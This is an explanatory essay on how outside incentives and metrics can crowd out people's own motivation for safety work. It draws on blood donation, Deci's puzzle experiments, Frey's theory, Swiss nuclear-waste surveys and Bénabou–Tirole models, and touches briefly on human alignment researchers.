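# Crowding out of safety motivation by external metrics

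## What it means for a metric to crowd out concern for safety

In the economics of motivation, crowding out is a fall in a person's own willingness to do a task after someone else starts to reward, punish or control it. This matters for safety because much safety work goes beyond what anyone can check.

Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant makes a weekly inspection round. When a pump sounds a little different from last month, or two alarms that should be independent go off together, she stays an extra hour to find out why. Nobody asked her to stay. She does it because people work next to that pump, and because she would think less of herself if she let it go. Then the company starts giving its engineers points for each fault they log from a list of forty known faults, with a bonus and a ranking at the end of the year.

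A year later she logs more of the listed faults than ever and has stopped lingering. She may care as much as before but have no time left after looking for the forty faults. Or the points may have changed how she sees the work, so that she now looks for faults to earn points, and odd noises earn none. Her behaviour would look the same either way. If the company dropped the scoring, an engineer who had only been short of time would go back to the pump, while one who had lost her concern might not. More free time would help the first engineer but do little for the second, and a longer list might make the second one worse. The scoring might also strengthen her concern, if she takes it as a sign that management has finally begun to care about faults.

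*Motivation Crowding Theory*, a survey of the evidence by the economists Frey and Jegen (2000), describes a roughly similar real case. A perfectionist girl in a violin class began to receive gold stars for practising a set amount of time. She lost interest in new, difficult pieces and filled the time with easy ones she already knew. Frey and Jegen offer this as an example of an incentive undermining motivation, but it is hard to be sure. The stars rewarded minutes of practice, and playing easy pieces is the easiest way to fill them, so a girl who loved the violin as much as ever might have done the same.

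### The terms

Intrinsic motivation here means the willingness to do a task for its own sake or out of professional or moral concern, without outside reward or penalty. Psychologists began with a narrower definition. In *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), the paper that started the experimental work, Edward Deci counts a person as intrinsically motivated when he receives "no apparent rewards except the activity itself". Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, a retrospective on that paper, speak of interest, enjoyment and curiosity. Economists use the term more broadly. Frey and Jegen include the work ethic, honesty in paying taxes, concern for nature and charitable giving, as well as ugly motives such as envy and vengeance.

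The wider meaning suits safety work, which people do for several reasons at once. Some of it is enjoyable, like the puzzle of tracking down a strange fault, but a lot of it is dull, like rereading logs or repeating a test that passed the last nine times. An engineer does the dull parts because she cares about the people who would be hurt and because she has professional norms, a sense of what a competent colleague would do. Self-respect matters most where nobody will ever find out whether she checked. On the strict psychological definition, her concern for others would count as extrinsic because its goal lies outside the task. But Ryan and Deci distinguish outside goals that push a person into acting from those she has endorsed as her own, and her concern is plainly of the second kind.

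The difference between enjoying a task and doing it out of duty matters here because the classic experiments mostly tested enjoyment. Frey and Jegen remark that boring tasks cannot show crowding out in the laboratory, because the participants have no intrinsic motivation to lose. Someone who performs a boring check out of duty does have motivation to lose, but separate evidence is needed to show whether it is lost in the same way as enjoyment.

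A metric incentive is any pay, penalty, ranking or legal consequence that depends on a measured indicator. Unmeasured work is valuable work that no indicator in use records, like the hour at the pump. Crowding out is a fall in intrinsic motivation caused by an outside incentive or control, and crowding in is a rise caused the same way. Economists also say that government borrowing "crowds out" private investment, but that is a response to interest rates and need not involve any change in what people want. The price effect works against crowding out. It is the ordinary result of an incentive, which makes the rewarded act more worthwhile. Effort substitution occurs when people move time and attention from unmeasured to measured work while caring as much as before.

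Alignment work is research and engineering that aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and to find where they do not. It includes running known tests and looking for failures that nobody has yet thought to test for, so the people who do it are in much the same position as the engineer.

### Titmuss and the price of blood

Richard Titmuss, a professor of social administration at the London School of Economics, first made the idea famous in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). The book compared Britain, where all blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many were paid. *The Gift of Blood* (Titmuss, 1971), an essay on the same research, estimated that Americans sold about half of the 8 million units collected each year in the mid-1960s, and that people giving freely to strangers supplied 7 percent. In New York City, the paid share rose from 14 percent in 1952 to 55 percent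 in 1966, while the share given freely by the community fell from 20 percent in 1956 to about 1 percent in 1966.

Titmuss claimed that a market in blood adds a second source of supply but also wears away the attitude that leads people to give. He argued that it also makes the blood less safe, which no one could measure at the time because laboratories had no test for hepatitis in donated blood. A patient's safety therefore depended on whether the donor told the truth about his health, and a donor who needed the five-dollar payment had a reason to lie. Titmuss cited a study of 68 heart-surgery patients at the US National Institutes of Health. Hepatitis developed in 53 percent of those who received almost entirely commercial blood and in none of those who received almost entirely volunteers' blood.

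In the terms above, the pint of blood is the measured output and the donor's honesty is unmeasured. The parallel with safety is close, but the hepatitis figures do not establish crowding out. Commercial blood banks bought from different people, many of them destitute or addicted, so the figures show that payment changed who supplied blood, but not that any individual donor came to care less.

The economist Kenneth Arrow reviewed Titmuss's book in 1972. He argued that a market only adds an option, since anyone who wants to give blood can still give it, and he saw no reason why a stranger's sale should make a gift less likely. He thought Titmuss had supplied neither a mechanism nor adequate evidence. The philosopher Peter Singer defended Titmuss in *Altruism and Commerce* (1973). He argued that because no amount of money could buy a pint of blood in Britain, sick people depended on the good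 will of others, and donors knew it. Once blood is for sale, anyone with money can do without that good will, so in Singer's view giving no longer means the same thing. He cited Titmuss's survey of British donors, in which nearly 80 percent of some 3,800 answers expressed a high sense of social responsibility. He also noted that the number of donations in England and Wales rose by 277 percent between 1948 and 1968, while in the United States collections by banks that relied mainly on unpaid donors fell between 1961 and 1967.

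Singer conceded that none of this isolates payment from everything else that differed between the two countries. British donors might have kept giving even alongside a commercial system. But he and Arrow also disagreed about how altruism works, and that disagreement still divides people who design incentives. Arrow thought of altruism as a scarce resource that society should save for the places where prices fail. On that view, an employer should pay for all the safety work that can be measured and rely on the staff's conscience for the rest. Singer thought altruism was more like a capacity that renews with use and weakens without it. If so, the same policy would gradually weaken the conscience the employer was relying on. Singer's evidence was thin. Drivers who had just seen someone help with a flat tyre were more likely to stop for a stranded motorist, which suggests that good examples encourage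 helping but doesn't show how payment affects it.

Randomised trials came decades later. *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) pooled five of them and found no clear effect of incentives. The odds of donating were 22 percent higher with an incentive, but the plausible range ran from 9 percent lower to 63 percent higher. One trial, *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (Mellström and Johannesson, 2005), found that payment cut the supply of women donors by almost half, and that letting them give the money to charity reversed the drop. It found no significant change among men, and Niza and colleagues report that larger studies did not reproduce this difference between the sexes.

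Niza and colleagues also correct a common misreading of Titmuss. He expected payment to bring worse blood, at a higher cost, and a less generous society, but he never predicted that it would reduce the total amount of blood. The number of pints collected could stay the same while all of this happened. They also found no trial that followed donors after the incentive ended, although behavior after an incentive ends is what psychologists had set out to measure.

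### Deci's puzzles

The psychological work began separately, with three small experiments from Deci's doctoral dissertation. Deci predicted that people who were paid for an activity would, once the payment stopped, do less of it than before they were paid. The usual view at the time was that payment adds to interest, so people would do more of the activity while paid and then gradually return to their original level.

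In the first experiment, 24 students came for three sessions on different days to work on Soma, a puzzle in which players fit solid pieces together to match pictured shapes. Halfway through each session, the experimenter made an excuse to leave the room for eight minutes. The students could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do something else. A hidden observer timed how long they spent on the puzzles, which Deci used as his measure of intrinsic motivation. In the second session, one group earned a dollar for each puzzle solved, while the other group didn't know about the payments. In the third session, neither group was paid, and the experimenter told the first group that the budget had run out.

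The students who had earned money spent much less of their free time on the puzzles in the third session than in the first. The others also lost some interest, but less. With so few participants, the difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

In the second experiment, Deci studied two teams of four headline writers at a college newspaper and paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, the unpaid team kept getting faster while the paid team barely improved. Speed is a doubtful measure of interest, though, and eight people is a very small sample. The third experiment repeated the puzzle sessions with praise instead of money, and the praised students kept their interest while the control group's declined. In follow-up work, Deci found that paying people just for turning up did not reduce their interest. The effect of a reward seemed to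 depend on whether it made people feel that they were acting for an external reason.

Ryan and colleagues openly acknowledge the 1971 study's weaknesses, and this carries some weight because Richard Ryan developed the resulting theory with Deci. They think a paper with such small samples and shaky findings would probably not be published today. They also doubt that a break in the middle of a session is really free time, as the students may still have felt they ought to perform. The case for the effect rests on the many later experiments, whose size and reliability researchers have disputed at length. The study's measure has lasted. It records how much time people give to a task when they believe nobody is watching and no reward is on offer, which is about as close as a laboratory gets to the engineer's hour at the pump.

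Still, Deci measured interest after the payments had stopped, whereas a plant's safety score normally stays in force. While it does, the price effect can hide any loss of interest in the scored task, and the loss would show only in work the score does not cover. But Deci paid people to solve puzzles and measured only the time they spent on puzzles, so his experiment cannot show whether lost interest in a rewarded task spreads to unrewarded ones. This spread is called motivational spillover, and it is the more worrying possibility for safety. Frey and Jegen suggest it happens at home, where children paid to mow the lawn may come to refuse other chores without pay. They offer this as an everyday observation rather than a finding.

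### How the idea reached economics

For about twenty years these two lines of work had little contact. Titmuss's readers did not cite the psychologists, and economists such as Arrow, who could have used a mechanism, did not know that the psychologists had proposed one.

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey brought the idea that payment can backfire from psychology into economics. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Economics* (Romaniuc 2016), a history based partly on correspondence with Frey, he and the psychologist Wolfgang Stroebe argued in the early 1980s that intrinsic motivation fitted easily within the standard economic model of self-interested choice. Psychologists then introduced him to the idea that payment could backfire at a meeting with economists in Austria. When Frey took it to the University of Chicago in the mid-1980s, the Nobel laureate George Stigler called it "ridiculous",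 and junior faculty advised him to read an economics textbook. Only Gary Becker, known for applying economic reasoning to family life and crime, encouraged it.

The resistance is understandable, since a basic principle of economics is that a higher price increases supply, and Frey was proposing that it sometimes reduces it. In articles from the early 1990s onwards, Frey widened the psychologists' finding in two ways that matter for metrics. First, he extended it from rewards to rules and penalties, so that a fine or an inspection could reduce motivation as Deci's payments did. Second, he argued that the effect could run in either direction, with people losing motivation when they feel an intervention is controlling and gaining some when they feel it is supportive. *How Intrinsic Motivation is Crowded out and in* (Frey, 1994) added that the effect is more likely where the task is interesting,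 the relationship between the two parties is personal, and the person doing the work has a say in it, all of which are true of many research teams.

### The question for AI developers

Whether safety scores could weaken the concern behind alignment work depends first on whether crowding out happens among professionals at all. Students solving puzzles have no licence or career at stake, and no colleagues who would notice if they stopped trying. Training and professional norms might protect a doctor's or an engineer's motivation from a bonus scheme, but they might also give her more to lose and more reason to take the scheme as an insult.

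The second step is to ask whether the effect would reach AI researchers when the incentive falls on their employer. Deci paid the person solving the puzzle, and American blood banks paid the donor. A regulator that fines or ranks AI developers acts on the company instead. Managers then decide whether researchers get a personal target, a larger budget, a new form to fill in or no change at all.

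## Frey's account, and how lost motivation differs from moved effort

People do less of a task for many reasons, so a fall in the amount of work doesn't prove that professionals' motivation has been crowded out. Crowding out can also occur without a fall, since an incentive can weaken someone's motivation and still get more work out of her. Frey's theory explains how this can happen. But he built it for a person with a single task, and safety staff have many, so it needs an addition before researchers can use it to tell an engineer who has stopped caring from one who has run out of time.

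### One task and two effects

Frey and Jegen start from an ordinary economic model of a worker, or of anyone else with a task to do. The person picks a level of performance, P. Performance brings benefits B and costs C, and both also depend on E, the strength of an outside intervention such as a bonus, a fine or an inspection. The person chooses P to make B(P,E) − C(P,E) as large as possible. Extra performance always brings some benefit, but less and less of it, while each extra unit costs more than the one before. The best level is therefore the point where a little more performance would bring exactly as much as it costs:

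B_P = C_P

The subscripts stand for rates of change, so B_P is the extra benefit from a little more performance. Now suppose the employer raises E slightly. The person moves to a new best level, where the two sides are equal again, so both sides must have changed by the same amount. Each side changes directly, because E has risen, and also indirectly, because P has moved in response:

B_PE + B_PP · dP/dE = C_PE + C_PP · dP/dE

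Collecting the terms in dP/dE gives Frey and Jegen's condition:

dP/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP)

The denominator is always positive, because costs rise at an increasing rate (C_PP is above zero) and benefits level off (B_PP is below zero). It affects how far performance moves, and the numerator determines the direction. C_PE is the change that the intervention makes to the cost of doing a little more. A bonus or a threatened fine makes it negative, because slacking now means losing the bonus or risking the fine. This is the price effect. B_PE is the change in the benefit of doing a little more, and it reflects changes in intrinsic motivation. Crowding out makes B_PE negative and crowding in makes it positive.

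Performance falls only if crowding out is larger than the price effect. Suppose a points scheme makes one more check worth 3 units more to the plant engineer but reduces the satisfaction she gets from it by 5 units. She will check less. If the scheme reduces her satisfaction by only 2 units, she will check more, and her manager will see a success even though she cares less than she used to. Standard economics sets B_PE, the crowding effect, at zero, so on that view an incentive always raises effort. An intervention with no price effect, such as a compulsory form that nobody reads, can change performance only through motivation.

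The equation doesn't explain why B_PE should ever be negative. Sliwka (2007) notes that in Frey's 1997 models, the unpleasantness of effort may simply rise with the reward. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole call Frey's treatment "reduced-form", meaning roughly that he assumes the effect instead of deriving it.

Frey and Jegen also draw the two effects as a supply curve, with reward on one axis and effort on the other. Normally a higher reward moves a person along the curve towards more effort. Crowding out shifts the whole curve, so that any given reward produces less effort than before. Once no intrinsic motivation is left to crowd out, higher rewards raise effort in the usual way, but from a lower starting point.

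Frey and Lorenz Goette's study of Swiss volunteers fits this account. Larger payments went with more volunteer work, but receiving any payment cut it by about four hours. At the median payment, volunteers worked less than they would have unpaid. If this pattern is general, most of the damage comes when an organisation first introduces a reward, and a token bonus may be the worst choice. Halving an existing bonus would also do little to restore the lost motivation.

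### When an intervention feels like control

Frey and Jegen trace the loss of motivation to two psychological processes, one of which concerns self-determination. When people feel that an intervention has taken a decision out of their hands, they come to see the reason for their action as external. The engineer used to log faults because she thought it mattered. Now the scheme also requires it, and either reason would be enough. She can't drop the scheme, so she gives up her own reason, which she can control. *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) calls this a rational adjustment. The term is odd, since people don't usually choose how much to care, but it is easy to imagine them gradually caring less.

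The other route to lost motivation is through self-esteem. Offering someone money for what she already does out of conviction can suggest that nobody noticed her conviction or believed in it. She feels that her employer doesn't value her involvement or competence, so she holds back.

An intervention that feels controlling harms both self-determination and self-esteem, while a supportive one can strengthen them. Frey and Jegen describe a woman with high blood pressure who failed to take her pills regularly, despite her doctor's warnings and a couple of trips to the emergency room. A new doctor asked her what time of day she thought would be best to take them, and after that she took them regularly.

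The theory becomes circular, and can never be proved wrong, if researchers call a bonus "controlling" only after effort has dropped. Frey and colleagues avoid this by naming conditions that an observer can check in advance. Motivation should hold up better where people take part in the decision. It should hold up worse where the two parties are in close contact, as Frey had already argued.

Frey and Jegen report one test of the point about close contact, Barkema's study of 116 managers in Dutch firms in 1985. Barkema measured how regularly and formally each manager's superiors evaluated him, and how well defined their criteria were. Among managers who answered to a distant parent company, closer evaluation went with longer working hours. Among those who answered to their own chief executive, it went with shorter hours, and for those under a board of directors there was no clear effect. By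 this logic, a national inspectorate should do less harm to an engineer's motivation than a supervisor who works closely with him. But the data come from a single year, and a chief executive might evaluate a manager more closely because the manager works shorter hours. Hours are also a crude measure, since they don't show what the managers did with them.

Economists reviewing incentives inside firms had found little crowding out. Frey and Jegen suggest that this is because successful firms learn to use incentives in a supportive way, and that crowding out may contribute to the failure of the others. That could well be true, but it also means that finding little crowding out in successful firms would hardly count against the theory. Evidence from places with less competition, such as public hospitals and schools, ought therefore to carry more weight.

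Some of Frey and Jegen's examples also fit other explanations. They cite Austin and Gittell's comparison of airlines, in which carriers that traced each late departure to its exact source were less punctual. The most punctual carrier recorded delays caused by staff simply as "team delay". Frey and Jegen count this as crowding in, because shared responsibility made staff more willing to help other units. But tracing blame also gives people a reason to hide mistakes and argue over whose fault a delay was. An airline that stops tracing blame could become more punctual even if nobody came to care more about punctuality.

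A cleaner approach is to hold the price effect fixed, as Bartels and Werthschulte did in an experiment with low-flow showerheads, which save energy. Some participants saw a price cut and others saw a subsidy of the same size. Demand rose by about 3 percent with the price cut and about 9 percent with the subsidy. Because the price effect was the same in both groups, something else about the subsidy must have produced the difference. It could have strengthened people's wish to save energy, but it may also have worked as a recommendation. A one-off purchase is also very different from years of professional work.

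### Spillover, and rules written for knaves

Frey and colleagues think motivational spillover can happen, which they call a motivation transfer effect. For instance, the plant engineer might take her points for listed faults as a sign of how her managers see the whole job, or what sort of employee they think she is, and so care less about the noisy pump too.

Frey and colleagues name spillover and give a plausible account of it, but their evidence is weak. They cite work by Knack showing that in the United States changes in voting, charitable giving and other kinds of cooperation tend to go together. That suggests people's civic motives are connected, but a general decline in civic norms would produce the same pattern without any incentive. They also mention psychiatric patients who were less willing to make their beds for free after being paid to do it. This is the ordinary after-effect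 of a reward on the same task, and it doesn't show that the effect spreads to other tasks.

Frey's most ambitious use of the theory is in law. The philosopher David Hume advised that anyone designing a government should suppose "every man" to be "a knave", and John Stuart Mill wanted constitutions to assume that people would abuse power. Many economists agree. They argue that people exploit the rules when they can, and that even if most people wouldn't, the few who would can do so much harm that the rules should fit the worst case. Frey and colleagues reply that rules written for knaves apply to everybody. Decent citizens notice that the state distrusts them, lose some of their civic virtue and obey the law less willingly, so the rules cause some of the behaviour they were meant to prevent.

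Their main evidence comes from taxes in the Swiss cantons, which differ in how far citizens can decide matters directly through assemblies, referendums and initiatives. Using data for 1965, 1970 and 1978, they report that the share of income hidden from tax authorities was 7.7 percentage points below average in the most directly democratic cantons, or about 1,600 francs less hidden per taxpayer. In the cantons with the least direct democracy, the share was 4 points above average. The chance of an audit and the size of the penalty made no statistically significant difference.

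This fits the idea that participation strengthens civic virtue. It is a weaker test of whether distrustful rules destroy that virtue, because a canton can hold many referendums and still audit its citizens strictly. Honest communities may also have been more willing to adopt direct democracy. And people who vote on how their taxes are spent may get more of what they want for the money, which would give them a selfish reason to pay.

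Frey and Jegen describe a laboratory game by Bohnet, Frey and Huck in which one player decides whether to offer a contract and the other decides whether to keep or break it. The researchers varied the chance that someone who broke a contract would have to bear the cost. When enforcement was weak, players chose their partners carefully and trustworthiness rose. When it was nearly perfect, the threat of penalties was enough, and trustworthiness made little difference. Results were worst in the middle, where players could rely neither on the law nor on each other. If that carries over to safety, a metric that catches about half of what matters could be more damaging than a very thorough one or none at all, although a game between strangers is weak evidence for this.

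In *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues*, Frey (2002) argues for a constitution that is strict enough to deter exploitation but still conveys basic trust in citizens and politicians. *In defense of knavish constitutions*, a later article in the journal *Public Choice*, disputes this, arguing that politics makes people into knaves whatever the constitution assumes, and that firm constraints cultivate virtue better than having none. On that view, an engineer at a strictly inspected plant might become more conscientious, because the inspections stop careless colleagues from setting the standard.

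The argument for writing rules with the worst case in mind is also strongest in safety, because one reckless operator can cause a disaster that hundreds of conscientious ones could not make up for. So even if Frey is right that distrustful rules reduce motivation, a regulator might reasonably accept that loss, though it would help to know how large it is.

### The Swiss nuclear waste survey

The best-known evidence for Frey's theory outside the laboratory is a survey that he and the economist Felix Oberholzer-Gee ran in Switzerland in the spring of 1993. They asked people in the region concerned whether they would permit a nuclear waste repository in their own community. According to Frey and Jegen, 50.8 percent agreed, 44.9 percent were opposed and 4.3 percent did not care where it was built.

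The researchers then repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate everyone living in the host community. They offered 2,500 francs per person per year to 117 people, 5,000 francs to 102 and 7,500 francs to 86. Median household income in the survey was 5,250 francs a month, so for a couple the top offer came to almost three months' income every year. Acceptance fell to 24.6 percent, and the size of the offer made no significant difference. A second survey of 206 residents found a smaller fall, from 41.0 to 27.4 percent, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the research.

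Frey and Jegen conclude that about a quarter of the respondents rejected the repository simply because it came with money. The study helps separate lost motivation from moved effort because answering yes takes no time and leaves no other task undone. Effort substitution therefore cannot explain the fall in acceptance, and neither can the price effect, which should have raised it.

The most serious remaining explanation is that residents took the money as a sign of danger. Governments don't usually pay people thousands of francs a year to live next to something harmless, so a resident who had thought the repository was safe might reasonably have changed her mind. In Frey and Jegen's equation, fear raises the perceived cost of agreeing and a weaker sense of civic duty lowers the benefit, so either produces the same fall in acceptance.

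People responded about the same to large and small offers, which partly answers the objection that they took the money as a sign of danger. If they had, 7,500 francs should have frightened more people than 2,500. But the larger sum was also worth more, so the two effects could have cancelled out. Or an offer of any size may have alarmed people equally.

The answers were also hypothetical, and Frey and Jegen describe the data as "verbal behavior". The same people answered both questions, so someone who had just agreed for free then had to say whether she would also agree for money. She lost no real money by refusing, and refusing may have looked more principled, so she might have decided differently in a real vote.

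A Pennsylvania study also had to account for social pressure. A developer offered jobs, cash and guaranteed property prices to any township that would take radioactive waste, but none volunteered. Oberholzer-Gee and Howard Kunreuther surveyed 509 township supervisors about how they would vote and how much local support they expected, both for the original offer and for one with three times the cash. Supervisors expected more public support for the larger offer. After the researchers controlled for this, tripling the cash lowered the supervisors' own willingness to support the project by 11 percentage points. Frey and Jegen count this as evidence of crowding out, but the result relies on a statistical adjustment to hypothetical answers, and the larger payment could have signalled a larger danger, as it could have in Switzerland.

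More recent studies offer more favourable evidence on compensation. In *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022) used a randomised choice experiment to test a local referendum combined with economic incentives, and found that the combination could solve the siting problem. Frey could fairly say that a referendum lets people take part in the decision, which is one of his conditions for keeping their motivation intact. In another version of the paper, Bonev and colleagues found that people became less willing to accept nuclear power when they faced having a repository nearby. They concluded that some of the opposition is free-riding by people who want the benefits of nuclear energy without the burden. To the extent that free-riding is the problem, compensation is a sensible remedy.

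The Swiss result shows that offering payment can sharply lower people's stated willingness to accept a burden, but it doesn't show whether the offer changed what they cared about or what they believed.

### Adding a task that nobody measures

The survey avoided effort substitution by asking for a single decision. In real safety work, effort substitution can occur because an hour spent on scored work leaves an hour less for everything else. Frey and Jegen's equation can't represent this because it includes only one kind of performance. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2015), a paper on performance pay and competition for talent, models two tasks. Employers can measure one of them, such as sales or short-term revenue. The other covers things like teamwork and long-term investment, which people do out of altruism, company spirit or love of a job well done.

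A stripped-down version of the model fits the plant engineer. Let a be her effort on unmeasured work, such as finding out why the pump sounds different, and b her effort on logging listed faults. Her payoff is

va + yb − (a² + b²)/2 − 0.5ab

Here v is how much she cares about the unmeasured work, and y is what she is paid under the metric for each unit of measured work. The squared terms mean that effort on either task becomes more tiring the more of it she does. The last term means that time and attention spent on one task make the other harder. Bénabou and Tirole leave the strength of this effect open, and 0.5 is a convenient value.

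She gets the highest payoff where a little more of either kind of effort would gain her nothing. That gives two equations, v = a + 0.5b and y = b + 0.5a, and solving them gives

a = (v − 0.5y)/0.75 and b = (y − 0.5v)/0.75

as long as neither comes out negative. Without a metric, y is zero and the formula for b is negative, so she does no measured work at all and a equals v. Suppose that v starts at 1 and that the metric, once in force, has y = 1.

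| Situation | Her concern (v) | Unmeasured effort (a) | Measured effort (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the metric | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Metric in force, concern intact | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Metric in force, concern reduced | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Metric withdrawn, concern intact | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Metric withdrawn, concern still reduced | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

If the engineer's concern stays intact, the metric cuts her unmeasured effort by a third, purely through effort substitution. This is the only effect possible in Bénabou and Tirole's version, because they keep v fixed. If the metric also lowers her concern to 0.7, her unmeasured effort drops to 0.27, but her score rises from 0.67 to 0.87 because she has fewer reasons to spend time on anything else. A manager who watched only the score would think the scheme worked better when the engineer had lost some of her concern.

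The loss of concern also reduces unmeasured effort more when the metric is in force. A drop of 0.3 in v lowers unmeasured effort by 0.3 without the metric and by 0.4 with it. The reduction is larger with the metric because the engineer replaces the lost effort with measured work, which makes the unmeasured work even more tiring.

Since the metric doesn't apply to the unmeasured task, any fall in v is motivational spillover. The example leaves out any concern she has for the listed faults themselves. If she had some, and the metric reduced only that concern, she would put less effort into the list than she otherwise would and have more left for the pump. So in this model, crowding out that stays within the scored task doesn't harm the unscored work. The harm comes from effort substitution and from spillover, which has the least evidence of any part of Frey's theory.

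A fall in unmeasured effort to 0.27 would not show whether an engineer had lost motivation or moved her effort to measured work. An engineer whose concern was still at 1 would put in the same unmeasured effort if she gave the metric a weight of 1.6. Her much higher score would in principle distinguish the two cases, but in practice nobody knows how much weight she gives the metric or how strongly the tasks compete.

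The two cases still need different remedies. Suppose the plant gives her protected hours for unmeasured work, so that the two tasks no longer compete and the last term of the payoff disappears. Her unmeasured effort then equals v, even with the metric in force. It returns to 1 if she had only been short of time, but is only 0.7 if she had lost some of her concern. Recovering the remaining 0.3 would require restoring that concern, for example by giving her a say in what the plant measures.

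### Three tests for lost motivation

The most direct test is to withdraw the metric and watch the unmeasured work. In the example, unmeasured effort returns to 1 if concern is intact and to 0.7 if it isn't. Measured effort goes back to zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. With real data, unmeasured work should be compared with the level its earlier trend would have led to. If engineers were already spending less time on odd noises each year, failing to return to the old level wouldn't show that the metric had reduced their concern. Deci needed an unpaid control group for the same reason.

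Frey and Jegen cite a well-known case in which a daycare centre in Israel began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness went up, and it stayed up after the centre dropped the fine. Frey and Jegen conclude that the fine had permanently destroyed the parents' motivation to be punctual. But the parents may also have learned that the centre tolerated lateness more readily than they had thought, which would also have kept lateness up after the fine ended.

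Losing a reward can also cause resentment. Benndorf, Rau and Sölch (2019), in *Gender differences in motivational crowding out of work performance*, first paid people for each unit of work and then switched them to a one-time payment. Performance dropped significantly, mostly because some men cut their effort sharply, while the women kept working well. Men who had never received the piece rate showed no such drop, so the earlier incentive mattered. Further treatments ruled out several alternative explanations. Still, outside a laboratory, someone who has just lost a bonus may work less hard for a while out of annoyance, which is different from a lasting loss of concern. Changes in staff can also look like individuals losing motivation. A plant that has used a scoring scheme for ten years may have attracted people who like scores and lost some who didn't, so its workforce could be less concerned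 about safety on average even though no individual has changed.

Removing the metric can also fail to reveal crowding out. The example assumes that v stays at 0.7 after the metric is removed. If the engineer cared less only because she felt controlled, her concern might recover as soon as the control ended. She would then look the same as someone who had only been busy, even though she had cared less about safety for years.

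Another test is to look at unmeasured work when time isn't scarce but the metric is still in force. If the engineer ignores the pump even on a quiet night shift, lack of time is a poor explanation. Deci's eight-minute breaks were a similar test. She must also be unable to use the free time to raise her score. If she can spend it logging more listed faults, the tasks still compete and her choice shows little. Even then, she may ignore the pump because she is tired. The test can also miss lost motivation, because a bored engineer may look into a strange noise just to pass the time.

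Researchers can also ask people about their motives, which is often the only practical option when a metric covers a whole profession and nobody plans to withdraw it. In *Crowding-Out of Intrinsic Motivation*, Rost and Osterloh report two studies of how performance-related pay affects motivation and what people say they intend to do. They suggest that such pay strengthens extrinsic motivation, which is the price effect. That alone doesn't show that intrinsic motivation has weakened, since someone can say that the bonus matters more to her than before and still care as much as ever about the people downwind of the plant. A questionnaire that asks her to divide 100 points among her reasons for working hides this, because any points she gives to the bonus must be taken from her other reasons.

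Professionals also have reasons to misreport their motivation. A doctor or engineer is unlikely to admit that she has stopped caring about safety, so a survey may miss a real loss of motivation. Staff who dislike a metric may say that it is destroying morale because they hope management will drop it. Overwork makes the answers harder to interpret, since people who never have time to do a job properly often become cynical about it, and a few months of lighter work might end that cynicism.

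Combining the tests therefore helps. An exhausted engineer might give bleak answers in a survey but go back to the pump once the metric is gone and she has rested. An engineer angry about a lost bonus might do less for a few months and then recover. If the same people still walked past the strange noise a year after the metric ended, despite having time to spare, moved effort would be hard to defend as an explanation.

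## What an incentive tells the person who receives it

Frey blamed lost motivation on feeling controlled or undervalued, but in 2003 Bénabou and Tirole offered an explanation that requires neither feeling. Someone offered a bonus may wonder why anyone thought it necessary, and the answer may put him off the work. Bénabou and Tirole borrow the idea from the sociologist Charles Cooley, who used the term "looking-glass self" to describe how people learn about themselves by working out what others must think of them.

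### A manager who knows more than the trainee

Suppose the chemical plant takes on a trainee for the night inspection round. The manager did the round for years and knows how tedious it is. The trainee has only a rough impression of this from a shift or two and canteen talk.

In the model, the manager (the "principal") knows c, which measures how much effort the task takes and how unpleasant it is. The trainee (the "agent") gets only σ, a noisy signal of c that the manager doesn't observe. A higher σ means a better impression of the task, which he is more likely to form if the round really is easy.

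She moves first and promises a bonus b if the task succeeds. He then decides whether to do it. If he works, the task succeeds with probability θ. Success is worth V to him, apart from any bonus, and W to her. V could include his satisfaction at having kept people safe. He works if

θ(V + b) ≥ ĉ(σ, b)

where ĉ(σ, b) is the cost he expects after considering both his own impression and the bonus. The bonus appears on both sides. On the left it makes success worth more, which is the price effect. On the right it changes what he believes about the job. If he already knew c, the right side would stay put and a bonus could only encourage him.

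For each bonus there is a weakest impression, σ*(b), at which he will still work. The manager chooses b to make her own expected gain as large as possible:

θ · Pr(σ ≥ σ*(b) | c) · (W − b)

A larger bonus makes him more likely to work but leaves her with less when he succeeds.

Bénabou and Tirole's Proposition 1 describes an equilibrium, in which each side correctly anticipates how the other behaves. If the manager would offer either of two bonuses, b₁ or a larger one, b₂, then the larger bonus gets more work done now because it persuades trainees with poorer impressions (σ*(b₁) > σ*(b₂)). Otherwise, she could pay less for at least as much work, and she would never offer b₂.

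She also keeps the larger bonus for worse tasks. If she offers a smaller bonus b₁ at cost c₁ and a larger bonus b₂ at cost c₂, then c₁ ≤ c₂. More trainees need persuading when the round is hard. When it is easy, most will have a good impression of it, and a bonus mostly pays them for work they would have done anyway.

The trainee can work this out, so the larger bonus lowers his opinion of the task:

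E[c | σ₁, b₁] < E[c | σ₂, b₂] for any signals σ₁ and σ₂

A trainee who gets the larger bonus expects a worse job than one who gets the smaller bonus, even if the first had the best possible impression of the job and the second had the worst. The first trainee's lower opinion of the job persists after the payment.

The trainee may not find out how burdensome the round really is. Bénabou and Tirole argue that he may be too discouraged to try it, or that one night may differ too much from the next for him to learn much from doing it. If the bonus makes him doubt the long-run value of the work, he might not find out for years whether he was right. Still, this kind of crowding out should be weaker among people who know the job well.

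### A bonus of 3

A simple case shows how a bonus can work once but discourage later unpaid work. Suppose success is certain (θ = 1), V is 5, and the cost is equally likely to be 4 or 8. The trainee would do the round without a bonus if the cost were 4, but would need a bonus of 3 if it were 8, assuming he works when he just breaks even.

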